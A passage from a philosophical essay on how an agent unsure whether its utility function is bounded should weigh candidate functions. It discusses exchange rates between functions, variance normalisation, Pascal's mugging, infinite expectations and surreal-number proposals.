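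Baker adds an argument about amplifications, which are theories that copy another theory's verdicts but multiply its stakes. The argument relies on Timothy Williamson's idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. If someone glances round a hall containing exactly fifty people and judges that there are at least fifty, they don't know it, because they could easily have made the same judgement with forty-nine people there. Now let k be the smallest multiplier that makes some theory fanatical. If an agent rejects the amplification by k because it is fanatical, it could easily have rejected the amplification by k − 0.0000001 for the same reason, although that one is not fanatical. He concludes that the agent doesn't know that the amplification by k is false.

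This argument is weaker than his others. An amplification just below the threshold may be false even though it isn't fanatical, so the agent's belief that it is false may have been correct. At most, it follows that the agent doesn't know exactly where the threshold lies. The agent might still know that every amplification beyond 1,000 × k is false. In that case, if the original theory is bounded, the remaining amplifications share a common bound, which also applies to their mixture.

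An agent whose doubts concern its own preferences may find it easier to rule out unbounded functions. If it has considered the gamble on 10^21 lives and firmly prefers the ten sure lives, it may know that its preferences don't match L. But an agent whose utility is the logarithm of the number of lives would also refuse that gamble, and the logarithm is unbounded. Any finite set of choices that fits a bounded function also fits an unbounded one that differs from it only for prizes larger than any in those choices.

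To know that its utility function is bounded, an agent would have to know how it would respond to every possible prize. It could learn this from a general policy. For example, an agent that starts with no lives might resolve never to give up one sure life for any number of lives if the chance of getting them is less than one in a thousand. If its preferences really follow that policy, it cannot value any number of lives more than a thousand times as much as one life.

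## In whose units should the candidate utility functions be added?

An agent that can't rule out L still has to decide how much a unit of L counts relative to a unit of B. The mixture M treats the two as equal. In the forum dispute about goal uncertainty, one participant objected that arguments of this kind use one of the two disputed functions to judge the dispute. The participant said that this in effect gives the unbounded function a probability of 1, and that 1 isn't a probability.

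The participant then applied the same reasoning in the opposite direction. On a bounded function's scale, an infinite reward is worth no more than a large finite one, so an agent that assumes its utility function is unbounded gains nothing and loses its wallet to every mugger. By that standard, the agent should always assume that its utility function is bounded.

Both versions of the reasoning apply to the choice between ten lives for certain and a 10^−12 chance of 10^21 lives. Taking the gamble loses nearly ten units on B's scale, while refusing it loses nearly a billion units on L's scale.

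The objection doesn't apply to M, which uses each utility function only for the possibility that the function is correct and keeps the credence in L at one in a million throughout. It does succeed against anyone who uses L to judge which utility function would be most beneficial to believe in.

To weigh B's ten units against L's billion in M, the agent needs an exchange rate that says how many units of B one unit of L is worth. Neither function supplies one. If we divide every value of L by 10^12, L still ranks all gambles as before, but the billion shrinks to 0.001 and the ten sure lives now win easily under the mixture.

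The same problem affects computer programs that make decisions for users whose preferences are only roughly known. Such a program can assign probabilities to several utility functions and average them. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, pointed out that the resulting decisions depend on the arbitrary scale chosen for each function. Suppose two functions are equally likely. The first gives two options the values 2 and 4, and the second gives them 1 and 0. The averages are 1.5 and 2, so the program picks the second option. Tripling the second function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but its values become 3 and 0, the averages become 2.5 and 2, and the program picks the first option.

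Adding the functions may still be possible. Someone with savings in dollars and yen has a total, even though they too need an exchange rate to work it out.

A theorem about social choice suggests that a consistent agent will end up adding its candidates. John Harsanyi considered a group that ranks gambles by expected utility, as each of its members does, and that respects any preference its members share. He proved that the group's ranking must match some weighted sum of the members' utility functions. We can replace the members with B and L. Suppose the agent prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one candidate favours it and neither opposes it. If the agent's overall preferences also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, they match a weighted sum of B and L in which both weights are positive. The theorem does not determine the weights.

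Each weight is a credence multiplied by an exchange rate, and the agent's choices reveal only the product. For example, one agent might have a one-in-a-million credence in L and count a unit of L as equal to a unit of B. Another might have a credence of one half in each but count a unit of L as a millionth of a unit of B. These two agents would make almost exactly the same choices. So the claim that even a tiny credence in L controls the agent's choices means little until someone fixes the exchange rate.

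### What the exchange rate changes

Let c be the number of units of B that one unit of L is worth. The mixture becomes

M(n) = 0.999999 × B(n) + 0.000001 × c × L(n)

If the gamble offers a 10^−12 chance of saving 10^21 lives, L contributes 10^−6 × c × 10^9 = 1000c to its value. Saving ten lives for certain is worth about 9.95, so the agent takes the gamble once c exceeds about 0.01. If c is 0.001, the gamble is worth only 1, and the agent saves the ten lives.

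A lower rate doesn't protect the agent from larger prizes, however:

| Value of c | Prize above which the gamble wins, at a chance of 10^−12 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^19 lives |
| 0.01 | about 10^21 lives |
| 10^−9 | about 10^28 lives |
| 10^−30 | about 10^49 lives |

A lower rate raises the threshold, as does a lower credence in L. Only a rate of zero removes the threshold, and L then has no influence on the agent.

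So the agent's choice of a positive rate matters for particular gambles, but it doesn't affect whether the mixture has a bound. Defending the bound with the forum objection therefore requires showing that the rate is zero, that it changes with the prize, or that no such rate exists, not just that one unit of L might be worth much less than one unit of B.

B and L are also nearly equal for small numbers of lives, which is some reason to set c at about 1. An agent that is confident about how much the first life matters, and is unsure only whether later lives matter less, should give the first life about the same value on both functions.

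One could instead match the functions at another point, such as the five-thousandth life. That life adds only 0.0067 units under B, so c is about 0.0067. The gamble on 10^21 lives is then worth 6.7, and the agent refuses it. But on this scale, the first life matters about 150 times as much if B is correct as it does if L is correct. Doubt about large populations does not seem to justify this difference in the value of the first life.

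An agent that is unsure of the rate can't average the possible rates either, because the result depends on the unit it uses. Suppose it thinks a unit of L is equally likely to be worth 1,000 units of B or a thousandth of one. If it calculates in units of B, a unit of L is worth about 500 on average. The gamble is then worth about 500,000 and the ten sure lives 9.95, so the agent should accept the gamble. If it calculates in units of L, a unit of B is worth about 500 on average. The ten sure lives are then worth about 5,000 and the gamble 1,000, so the agent should refuse.

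The two calculations use the same credences but disagree because averaging several rates gives a different result from averaging their inverses and then inverting that average. To decide between them, the agent would need a further standard whose value is the same whichever function is correct. But calculating in units of L only postpones the problem, since multiplying the prize by ten makes the gamble worth 10,000.

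### Shared best and worst outcomes

One way to avoid choosing a rate by hand is to rescale every candidate to cover the same range. In utility elicitation, researchers work out someone's utility function by asking about choices, and they customarily give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 (*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, 2012). Any other outcome has a utility of p if the person is indifferent between it and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

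In the choice between ten sure lives and the gamble, the worst outcome is no lives and the best is 10^21. After rescaling, the functions give these values:

| | B from 0 to 1 | L from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No lives | 0 | 0 |
| Ten lives | 0.00995 | 10^−20 |
| 10^21 lives | 1 | 1 |
| The gamble | 10^−12 | 10^−12 |

The mixture now values the ten sure lives at about 0.00995 and the gamble at 10^−12, so the sure option is worth about ten billion times as much. Making the prize bigger doesn't change the gamble's value, because the largest prize always has a utility of 1. The exchange rate c is now 1000/N, where N is the number of lives in the best outcome. As N grows, c falls in inverse proportion, and the two changes cancel.

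This protects the agent almost too well. Even with a credence of 99 per cent in L, it would still choose the ten sure lives, because L's preference for the gamble has shrunk to a trillionth of a unit. It would accept the gamble only if its credence in B were below about one in ten billion, so a tiny credence in B can now control its choices, as it originally worried a tiny credence in L would.

Boutilier examined when it makes sense to average utility functions, and his answer relies on a condition called extremum equivalence. All the candidates must have the same best and worst outcomes, and the value the agent gives each of these outcomes must not vary between candidates.

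To see why this is enough, we can treat the agent's doubt as a lottery whose first stage selects B or L. If B is selected, ten sure lives are as good as a 0.00995 chance of the best outcome. If L is selected, they are as good as a 10^−20 chance. Weighted by the agent's credences, the ten lives are as good as a chance of about 0.00995 overall. The gamble is as good as a 10^−12 chance under either function. Since the best outcome is worth the same whichever function is correct, the agent is comparing two chances of the same prize and should take the larger.

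B and L don't meet this condition in general. They agree that no lives is the worst outcome, but both rank more lives above fewer, so they have a best outcome only if there is a largest possible population. Even if 10^21 were the largest, the agent would have to believe that 10^21 lives matter no more if L is correct than if B is. The first life would then matter about 10^18 times as much if B is correct as if L is. Someone who takes L seriously because it might make vast populations matter much more won't accept this.

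Medical researchers make a similar assumption about the other end of the scale. According to *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013), they commonly include the patient's own death among the outcomes and presume that it is equally bad for everyone. This gives different patients' utility functions a common point. But if one patient minds dying far more than another, the scale hides that difference and makes the two appear to disagree about everything else.

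Another problem with rescaling to the available outcomes is that an option the agent would never choose can change how it ranks the others. Suppose the agent gives L a credence of 0.6, and can have either 2,000 lives for certain or an even chance of 10,000. With 10,000 lives as the best outcome, the sure option scores 0.47 and the gamble scores 0.50, so the agent gambles. Now suppose there is also a third option, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a billion lives. B and L both rank it last, but a billion lives is now the best outcome, so L's values for the first two options shrink almost to nothing. The sure option now scores 0.35 and the gamble 0.20, so the agent takes the 2,000 lives.

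An agent that chooses this way does not keep a single ranking of gambles across choices. It can therefore satisfy Harsanyi's condition about shared preferences in each choice without fixed weights for B and L. But someone can reverse its decisions by offering it a worthless ticket.

The agent could also compare the candidates without a shared best outcome, by considering outcomes together with which function is correct. For example, it could ask whether it would rather have ten lives if B is correct or a one-in-100,000 chance of a million lives if L is correct. If it is indifferent, then c is about 1, because 9.95 units of B equal 10 units of L. The agent could never face this choice, because it has no control over which function is correct, and it may be unable to answer the question. But if it can answer, it has found an exchange rate, and M is a meaningful sum for it. The agent whose values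 depended on twenty unseen coin tosses had such an exchange rate.

### Equal variance

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose another way to rescale moral theories. They intend it for theories that measure how much better one option is than another, but don't share a unit. The aim is to give theories with equal credence an equal say in what the agent does. As Baker explains, their method adjusts each theory's values so that their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1. If a theory's values for the available options have mean m and standard deviation s, an option with value v gets the new value

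m + (v − m)/s

Theories that consider every option equally good keep their original values.

Unlike the range, the variance depends on all the options. Suppose one theory assigns 100 to one of ten options and 0 to the rest, while another assigns 100 to five and 0 to the other five. Both have a range of 100. Their standard deviations are 30 and 50, so rescaling both to a standard deviation of 1 makes the gap between good and bad options 3.33 on the first theory and 2 on the second. The first theory's larger gap makes up for the fact that it sets only one option apart from the others.

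With only two options, the values end up exactly 2 units apart under any theory that isn't indifferent between them. B then favours the ten sure lives by 2 and L favours the gamble by 2, so the agent follows whichever function it thinks more likely to be correct, even if the prize is raised to 10^24 lives.

Since this method uses the values of options instead of outcomes, it doesn't silence L as the shared range did. How much credence L needs before the agent takes the gamble on 10^21 lives depends almost entirely on how the agent matches the scales:

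| How the agent matches B and L | Credence in L above which it gambles |
|---|---|
| Equal value for the first life | about one in 100 million |
| Equal value for the five-thousandth life | about one in 680,000 |
| Equal variance across the two options | one half |
| Equal range across the possible outcomes | all but about one in ten billion |

The method requires a finite number of options, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively count only those available in the decision at hand. It also can't handle the full St. Petersburg gamble, because L gives it infinite value and so has no finite variance to rescale.

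Baker's more basic objection is that the method ignores how much is at stake. He imagines someone with equal credence in two outlooks. One is Peter Singer's early view that we must make great sacrifices to help people in severe need. The other is Dudeism, a mock religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches people to take it easy. It seems this person should spend much more of their time and money on helping others than on bowling, because so much more is at stake if Singer is right. Yet normalisation gives the two outlooks equal weight.

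The same thing happens with B and L when the agent can risk 10,000 secure lives for a 99.995 per cent chance of ten billion. Keeping the 10,000 is better under B by less than 0.005 units, while the exchange is better under L by almost ten billion. Normalisation makes both differences equal to 2, so the tiny difference under B leads an agent with a credence of 51 per cent in B to keep the 10,000 lives.

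Baker concludes that people who want to maximise expected choiceworthiness face a dilemma. They want large stakes to count for more, but they don't want a theory with enormous stakes to decide everything when they have only a tiny credence in it. It is hard to see how a rule that adds up weighted values could satisfy both wishes.

His objection assumes that we can compare the stakes across theories before normalising them. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on Singer's view, normalisation leaves nothing out. This position is reasonable for some pairs of moral theories, the kind for which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord proposed the method. It is much less convincing for B and L, which assign value to the same thing and nearly agree about the first hundred lives. Anyone who wants to use equal variance to protect the bound has to explain why such similar functions have no common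 unit.

### A universal scale

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think many other moral theories share a common unit. On their universal scale account, the strength of a moral reason is a quantity independent of any particular theory. Different theories are competing accounts of how strong our reasons are, all on the same scale, just as two people's guesses about a mountain's height can compete because both are in metres.

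Baker illustrates this with someone who could lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. This person has a credence of one third in Kant's ethics, which forbids the lie, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, which slightly favours it.

| | Kant's ethics | Utilitarianism | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

The person should tell the truth, even though they think utilitarianism is more likely to be correct. Baker's numbers only illustrate the intuition that a lie would be a serious wrong if Kant is right and a tiny benefit if he isn't. That intuition has to be about the size of the units as well as the order of the options, because if each Kantian unit counted for less than about a fifty-fifth as much, the person should lie.

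On this account, each multiple of a theory is a different theory. A theory that gives every life a thousand units differs from L on how much lives matter, even though the two rank all gambles alike. The agent therefore has to ask which multiples of B and L are likely to be true, rather than invent an exchange rate between B and L.

If the account is correct, it establishes as much of the third premise as the argument about bounds needs. Every positive multiple of L is unbounded, so any positive credence in one makes the mixture unbounded, unless something cancels it.

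The account also creates a new difficulty for agents with no credence in L. Suppose an agent gives a credence of one half to 2 × B, one quarter to 4 × B, one eighth to 8 × B and so on. Each of these theories contributes about 1 to the expected value of saving one life, so that value is infinite, as is the expected value of saving ten. The two options therefore can't be ranked by expected value, although every theory in the sum is bounded and implies that saving ten lives is better.

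However, even if the scale exists, the agent must still work out where each theory belongs on it, and has little except intuition to help it choose between a theory and its amplifications.

The account also doesn't help an agent that is unsure only about its own preferences. If a utility function only summarises preferences between gambles, then L and 1000 × L represent the same preferences, and there is nothing else for a universal scale to measure. The agent would have to get an exchange rate from somewhere else, such as a preference about what should happen under each function. This is one reason the argument is stronger when the doubt is about what is valuable.

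### Can transitivity replace common units?

The blog post that proposed Deals A, B and C in late 2025 drew an objection along these lines. A commenter argued that the post's argument treats value as something countable, like apples or money. If we put two apples together with two pears, the commenter said, we get two apples and two pears, and there is no natural unit for the total. The commenter added that even if each theory of value could use numbers, there would be no reason to think different theories' numbers share a scale, and that this alone blocks the argument.

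The blogger replied that the argument doesn't need common units. One only has to find something that is clearly better on one theory than something else is on another. For someone evenly divided between bounded and unbounded value, the blogger proposed this chain:

1. Creating 10,000 happy people if value is bounded is less good than creating 10 trillion people if value is unbounded. (The reply has "suffering people" for the second group, presumably by mistake.)
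2. Creating 10 trillion people if value is unbounded is less good than a one-in-a-googol chance of creating infinitely many if value is unbounded.
3. By transitivity, the one-in-a-googol chance is better than creating the 10,000 happy people if value is bounded.

This is better than the original comparison between Deals A and B, because it is stated only in terms of people, not units of value. It also needs fewer assumptions than a full common scale, because the agent can judge that one thing is better than another without saying how much better.

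But the first step still compares value across the two theories, and transitivity can't supply that comparison. It only carries the result along to the third step. For an agent that averages B and L with equal credence, accepting the first step amounts to accepting that

0.5 × 999.95 < 0.5 × c × 10^13

This is true only if c is greater than about one ten-billionth, so the first step implicitly requires a minimum exchange rate. An agent with a lower rate, or with no rate, can reject that step and still have transitive preferences.

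In the original post, the blogger also concedes that units matter. The blogger doubts that a similar argument could show that duty-based ethics should outweigh consequentialism, because their units are incommensurable, and allows that a non-fanatical theory of value with incommensurable units might escape the argument too. Incommensurable units would be an obstacle only if the appeal to transitivity required common units.

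The argument therefore needs a comparison between the theories, as the commenter says, but only a modest one, as the blogger says. If 10 trillion people aren't enough for the first step, one can use more. Someone who rejects that step for every finite number must think either that no number of happy lives, if L is correct, could matter as much as 10,000 do if B is correct, or that the two can't be compared. The first view is hard to reconcile with the belief that a single life matters about equally on both functions. The second is consistent, but it rules out saying that saving a billion people if L is correct would matter more than saving one person if B is correct.

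## Does doubting the whole utility function leave an agent unable to choose?

Another possible reply to the argument is that an agent that doubted its whole utility function would have no basis for choosing, so it could not conclude that it should pay the mugger or do anything else. An agent needs some idea of what matters before it can compare B with L or set an exchange rate between them.

The forum post *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty* describes a common feeling that even our most fundamental goals may be uncertain in some sense. Whether this doubt stops an agent from choosing depends on what else the agent thinks its goals might be.

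### Every candidate and its opposite

Suppose the agent has a credence of one quarter in each of B, L, −B and −L. On −B and −L, fewer happy lives are always better. For any number of lives n, the mixture is

0.25B(n) − 0.25B(n) + 0.25L(n) − 0.25L(n) = 0

Every population has the same value, so the agent has no reason to prefer ten lives to none, or either to a gamble. The same happens whenever the agent gives each candidate utility function the same credence as its negative. The mixture may equal a constant other than zero, because each function's zero point is arbitrary, but it still ranks all options equally.

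Doubt about whether anything matters is much less disruptive. A function that gives every outcome the same value adds the same amount to every option. An agent with a credence of 0.999 in such a function and 0.001 in B therefore chooses as if it were certain of B, because multiplying B by 0.001 changes only its unit. Doubt leaves the agent with no preferences only if it is about which outcomes are better and is exactly balanced. With a credence of 0.501 in B and 0.499 in −B, the mixture is 0.002 × B, and the agent again chooses as if it were certain of B.

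An agent whose credences balance exactly can still have a reason to prefer one option if it can learn more. Suppose it gives L and −L a credence of one half each, and can create ten lives or none. Both options have an expected value of 0. But if the agent first finds out which function is correct, and creates the lives only if it is L, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It should therefore investigate. It has no basis for choosing only if nothing it could learn would bear on which function is correct.

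Two readers of Freeman's offer tried to rebut it with a balance of this kind. One asked why they shouldn't think it equally likely that Freeman was a god who would do exactly the opposite of what he promised. If both are equally likely, the promised gains and losses cancel.

When the stakes are enormous, an option can have a large expected value even if its chances of helping and harming are almost equal. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* describes someone who estimates that a billion-dollar project would reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction, by one in 100,000. This person estimates that such a catastrophe would destroy 10^25 years of healthy life, so the project saves an expected 10^20 years, or 10^11 per dollar. Now suppose the project might instead increase the risk by the same amount. If help and harm are equally likely,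 its expected value is zero. If the chance of helping is 50.0001 per cent and the chance of harming is 49.9999 per cent, the project still saves an expected 200,000 years per dollar. It would be a strange coincidence if the agent's evidence made help and harm exactly equally likely.

### Doubt about how to handle doubt

An agent that averages its candidate utility functions can also doubt whether it should average them. It then needs a rule for handling that doubt, but it can doubt that rule too, and so on without end. If the agent has to settle all these questions before it acts, it will never act.

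In a forum discussion about whether a mind built around a utility function would be simple, one user argued that such a mind would need a separate system to manage its uncertainty, and then another to manage any uncertainty in that system. The user thought that human brains avoid this problem because they weigh actions, methods for choosing actions, and methods for choosing those methods in a single process. The other participant replied that an agent with a simple utility function can still be very unsure what its actions will lead to, and that delaying a decision to gather information is sometimes the best choice under that function.

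The observation about brains explains how people stop deliberating, but it doesn't show whether they stop in the right place. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) leaves this question open. It distinguishes doubt about morality from doubt about which theory of rational choice is correct, and discusses only the first because the second would need a book of its own.

Averaging over the rules themselves doesn't remove the mugger either. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million credence that it should average, and otherwise thinks it should follow the candidate most likely to be correct. In the choice between ten sure lives and a 10^−12 chance of 10^21, averaging favours the gamble by about 990 units on M, while following the likelier candidate favours the ten lives by about 9.95 units on B. If the agent now averages the two rules in the same way, averaging contributes only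 about 0.001 in favour of the gamble, so the agent chooses the ten lives. But if the prize rises to 10^27 lives, averaging favours the gamble by a billion units and contributes about 1000. The agent then takes the gamble, although it was almost certain that it shouldn't average.

The regress is harmless if the agent can act on a rule without first having another rule for choosing it. People do this constantly. Someone can decide how to divide an inheritance without a theory of how confident to be in theories of fairness. If they later doubt the method, they will have other beliefs and values to judge it by.

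### Revising values a piece at a time

In the same way, an agent can question any of its values without doubting all of them at once. While it wonders whether the ten-thousandth life matters as much as the first, it can still be sure that happy lives are good, that ten are better than one, and that it shouldn't hurt people for fun. Later it may question one of these while relying on its other values, including its view about the ten-thousandth life.

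The forum critic who objected to using one function's units to judge the dispute made a similar distinction. The critic thought expected utility might be a legitimate way to decide whether one values a particular thing at all, but not to settle what one's whole utility function is.

An agent that doubted its whole utility function would risk being unable to choose, but an agent unsure only about the bound doesn't face this problem. B and L agree on a great deal, and the agent is unsure only about how quickly value grows in large populations. This small doubt is enough for the argument. The mixture M still ranks the gamble on 10^21 lives above ten sure lives, and the agent can act on that ranking.

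Relying on the rest of one's values even strengthens the argument in one respect. If the agent has a settled view of how much the first life is worth, it can use that value as a natural exchange rate between B and L. An agent with no settled values could more easily deny that mixing the two makes sense.

### Ties between infinite options

So far the prizes have been finite. If the agent also considers gambles with infinite expected value, its small credence in L can leave it unable to choose after all.

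Under M, the St. Petersburg gamble has infinite expected utility. Suppose the agent instead rolls a die and plays only if it lands on six, getting nothing otherwise. The expected utility of this plan is

1/6 × ∞ + 5/6 × 0 = ∞

The plan ties with playing for certain. So does any other act with some chance, however small, of leading to the gamble, as long as its other possible results have a finite expected value. Baker notes that Alan Hájek made this point about Pascal's wager. If believing in God has infinite expected utility, then so does everything else, because anything a person does might lead to belief. One participant in the discussion of Freeman's offer imagined someone who responds to the wager by committing sins. A life of sin might end in conversion, so sinning also has infinite expected utility.

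An agent can break some of these ties by comparing the options at each stage instead of comparing two infinite totals. If the agent's credence in L is q, L adds nq over the first n tosses if the agent plays outright and nq/6 if it rolls the die first. The gap grows without limit as n increases, so the agent will play outright. But this brings back the behaviour that the bound was supposed to prevent. The method also requires a way to match the stages of the two options, and there is no obvious way to do this for the promises of two unrelated gods.

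Infinite expectations can arise without gods or infinitely valuable outcomes. In the forum discussion *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining 2*, one person argued that our actions can have only finite effects because they can only ever reach a finite region of space. Another asked whether anyone could name an upper limit on those effects with 100 per cent confidence. Someone who can't, the second person suggested, could face a prospect in which an effect of size 2^n has probability 1/2^n for every n, which makes the expected effect infinite. But someone who can't name a limit with certainty need not have these particular probabilities. If the probabilities of larger effects fall fast enough, the expected effect is finite even though there is no largest possible effect.

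### Totals with no value

The agent is worse off if it also gives some credence to infinitely bad results. Suppose it has a credence of 10^−9 in a moral theory on which telling the truth is infinitely good, and 10^−15 in one on which telling the truth is infinitely bad. The expected choiceworthiness of telling the truth then includes

10^−9 × ∞ − 10^−15 × ∞ = ∞ − ∞

which is undefined. The agent thinks the first theory a million times likelier, but multiplying by infinity erases the difference.

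Nick Bostrom called this failure infinitarian paralysis. Baker argues that it threatens many people who maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC), because for any option they will have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely good and some in one on which it is infinitely bad. MacAskill and colleagues treat MEC as their default rule, and defend other approaches when an expectation isn't well defined. Baker quotes them as admitting that infinitarian paralysis, if unsolved, "simply breaks MEC".

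An agent can still make some choices without an expected value. MacAskill and colleagues remark that if all the theories one takes seriously forbid one option and permit the same alternative, that is an important consideration against the first. By similar reasoning, an agent unsure whether its utility function is B or L can choose to save eleven people instead of ten, because both functions favour saving eleven. But this doesn't help when the candidate functions disagree, as B and L do about the gamble on 10^21 lives.

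It is also unclear what an agent would do if its rule gave no verdict, since doing nothing is itself an option that the rule can't recommend. In a forum discussion of de Blanc's theorem, one user asked what an AI with an unbounded utility function would decide, and whether it would just crash. Another replied that the expected utility calculation has no answer. The second user ignored possibilities that resembled Pascal's mugging when making their own decisions, but admitted to having no perfect way of recognising them.

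### When the order of addition matters

An agent can sometimes avoid an undefined total by combining its candidate utility functions before calculating a gamble's expected value. Suppose it has a credence of one in a million in L, the same in −L, and the rest in B, and someone offers it the St. Petersburg gamble. If it combines the candidates first, L and −L cancel for every number of lives, leaving 0.999998 × B, and the gamble is worth about 10.1. If it instead calculates the gamble's expected value under each candidate first, L gives ∞ and −L gives −∞, so the total is undefined.

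Both methods use the same terms. Each toss adds q through L and subtracts q through −L, where q is one in a million, and the agent can group these terms in several ways:

| Order of addition | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates, one toss at a time | (q − q) + (q − q) + … | 0 |
| All of L, then all of −L | (q + q + …) − (q + q + …) | undefined |
| Two tosses of L for each toss of −L | (q + q − q) + (q + q − q) + … | ∞ |

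The last method leaves nothing out, because there are infinitely many tosses of each kind and the agent eventually reaches them all.

The order can also produce different finite answers. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, on toss k, and a second coin then decides whether the agent gains or loses 2^k/k units. The possible gain on toss k adds 1/(2k) to the expected utility, and the possible loss subtracts the same amount. The total is 0 if each gain is added to its matching loss, but about 0.35 if two gains are added for every loss. A forum user who mentioned a gamble of this type pointed out that changing the order can make it add up to anything. The user had an unbounded utility function, but chose probabilities that ruled such gambles out.

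The order of summation makes no difference if the sum would still be finite if every negative term were made positive. Ordinary decisions meet this condition, so nobody has to choose an order until infinite prospects appear. An agent that regards the mixture as its utility function will naturally sum over the candidate utility functions first. Under moral uncertainty, the agent usually calculates each option's expected value under each theory first, then averages those values across theories.

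Adding the candidate utility functions first helps only if they cancel exactly, because any surplus credence in L makes the gamble's expected utility infinite again. It also does not help when the gains and losses both come from one function, as in the example in *Utility need not be bounded* that reverses the sign of every other St. Petersburg prize.

### What the paralysis refutes

MacAskill and colleagues don't think these difficulties are special to moral uncertainty. Baker quotes their view that whatever best solves the problem for uncertainty about facts is likely to solve it for uncertainty about morality. An agent certain of L can be paralysed without any doubt about its values, but certainty of B would prevent the paralysis, and an agent that doubts the bound loses that protection.

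This inability to choose does defeat the 2011 version of the argument, which was meant to show that everyone should send Freeman their money. If keeping the money also has infinite or undefined expected utility, the calculation gives no reason to send it.

The version with a finite prize still works, because M gives definite values to ten sure lives and to a 10^−12 chance of 10^21. But an agent can rely on those values only if it leaves infinite prospects out of the calculation, and regularity, the usual support for the first premise, makes this hard. If the agent can't leave them out, its options will rarely have finite expected values on the mixture, so maximising expected value on the mixture, as the second premise requires, can't be a complete rule for it. The agent is still unsure whether its utility function is bounded, and it needs another way to act on that uncertainty.

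Freeman and another participant disagreed about whether failures like this are evidence for a bound. The participant objected that Freeman seemed to recommend a bounded utility function because an unbounded one was impractical. The participant thought their own utility was probably linear in the number of people, and didn't want to rule this out just because current decision theory couldn't handle it. "The utility function is not up for grabs," they wrote. Freeman agreed, but said that introspection doesn't reveal what the function is. He argued that predicting someone's preferences requires both a utility function and a procedure for making decisions with it, so an unbounded function with no workable procedure explains nothing about those preferences.

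Freeman's argument is a good reason to describe people's actual choices with a bounded utility function. It is a weaker reason to think that value itself is bounded, since the value of happy lives could be proportional to their number even if nobody had a sensible way to choose between infinite gambles.

### Surreal numbers

The problem may lie in the arithmetic of ∞, which gives the same expected value to a certainty of infinite value and a one-in-six chance of it. Baker considers a proposal by the philosophers Chen and Rubio to use surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that behave much more like ordinary ones. One of these, ω, is larger than every finite number. Adding 1 to it makes it larger, halving it makes it smaller, and ω − ω = 0.

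This breaks the ties, because a one-in-six chance of a prize worth ω is worth ω/6, which is less than ω. The total for telling the truth, which was undefined, is now 10^−9 × ω − 10^−15 × ω. This is a positive infinite number, so the agent should tell the truth.

However, a googolth of ω is still larger than any finite number, so an agent that uses surreal numbers would give up 10^21 certain lives to raise its chance of the infinite prize by one in a googol. Baker concludes that the proposal prevents paralysis but brings back fanaticism, in a form that Beckstead and Thomas call "infinity obsession". He thinks the same of other ways of representing infinite value, such as ranking options by their infinite part and using the finite part only to break ties.

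The discussion of Freeman's offer shows what this obsession might look like. A participant suggested using the hyperreals, another number system with infinite numbers, and pointed out that Freeman would then not get his dollar. If sending it gives a 10^−20 chance of infinite value, and saving it for a more promising opportunity gives a 10^−15 chance, saving it is better. Freeman replied that he didn't care about the dollar. He wanted to know whether a hungry person could decide to eat an apple by thinking about the apple instead of how unlikely gods might react.

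Others answered that eating would still be the better choice, because staying alive improves the chance of reaching an infinite good. One added that an agent might be able to estimate or prove this without considering every god separately. Freeman doubted that anyone could do so reliably, and expected the decision to depend in practice on whichever gods had come to the person's attention in the last minute. If the others are right, the agent mostly behaves normally, but its reason for eating lunch is a remote chance of infinite value.

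Surreal arithmetic, unlike ordinary arithmetic, also lets an agent give the infinite prize a credence of 1/ω, which is above zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. The prize's expected value is then 1/ω × ω = 1, about the value of a single life. This seems to satisfy regularity without letting the prize dominate the agent's choices. But evidence that makes the prize a trillion times more likely would still leave the credence smaller than every positive ordinary number, so the agent could hardly learn that the prize was real. And a prize worth ω² would have an expected value of ω at that credence, so a mugger could get around this defence by promising more.

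### The best chance of an infinite good

Another repair keeps ∞ but stops multiplying by it. The agent subtracts its probability of an infinitely bad result from its probability of an infinitely good one, and chooses the option with the highest score:

p(∞) − p(−∞)

Every option now has a score between −1 and 1, so no total can be undefined. Rolling a die for an infinite prize scores 1/6 and taking the prize outright scores 1, so the two options don't tie.

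Baker objects that an agent using this rule would ignore everything finite. He imagines a choice between two prospects that almost certainly lead to an enormous amount of extreme suffering and a third that is certain to lead to an astronomical amount of good. With some figures added, the choice looks like this:

| Prospect | p(∞) | p(−∞) | Otherwise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 × 10^−12 | 10^−12 | enormous suffering | 10^−12 |
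| Second | 3 × 10^−12 | 10^−12 | enormous suffering | 2 × 10^−12 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | astronomical good | 0 |

The agent must choose the second prospect, and would still prefer the first to the third. Baker calls this "intuitively intolerable". He also doubts that the rule would give reasonable advice in practice, and thinks that even if it did, it would be for the wrong reason. Freeman had the same complaint about the apple.

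A participant in the discussion of Freeman's offer noticed that maximising the probability of an infinite payout is roughly the same as having a bounded utility function that gives 1 to every history with an infinite payout and 0 to all others. Counting infinitely bad results as −1 gives the rule that Baker criticises. An agent that follows this rule has a bounded utility function, but still gives up any finite good for the slightest improvement in its chance of an infinite one. So a bound alone doesn't guarantee that ordinary goods count for anything. B avoids this because it gives the first life almost a thousandth of the most any outcome could be worth.

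The rule also can't rank the St. Petersburg gamble against saving ten lives for certain. Every prize in the gamble is finite, so both options score 0. The agent could instead count an infinite expected value as an infinite result. The gamble would then score q, the agent's credence in L, and would beat saving the ten lives however small q was. But if saving the ten lives has any chance of leading to a St. Petersburg gamble later, it also has infinite expected value under L, so it scores q too and the options tie again.

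## How could an agent act on its doubt without adding up utilities?

According to the argument's second premise, the agent should choose by the mixture M. Philosophers have proposed several other rules for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and an agent unsure of its utility function could use any of them.

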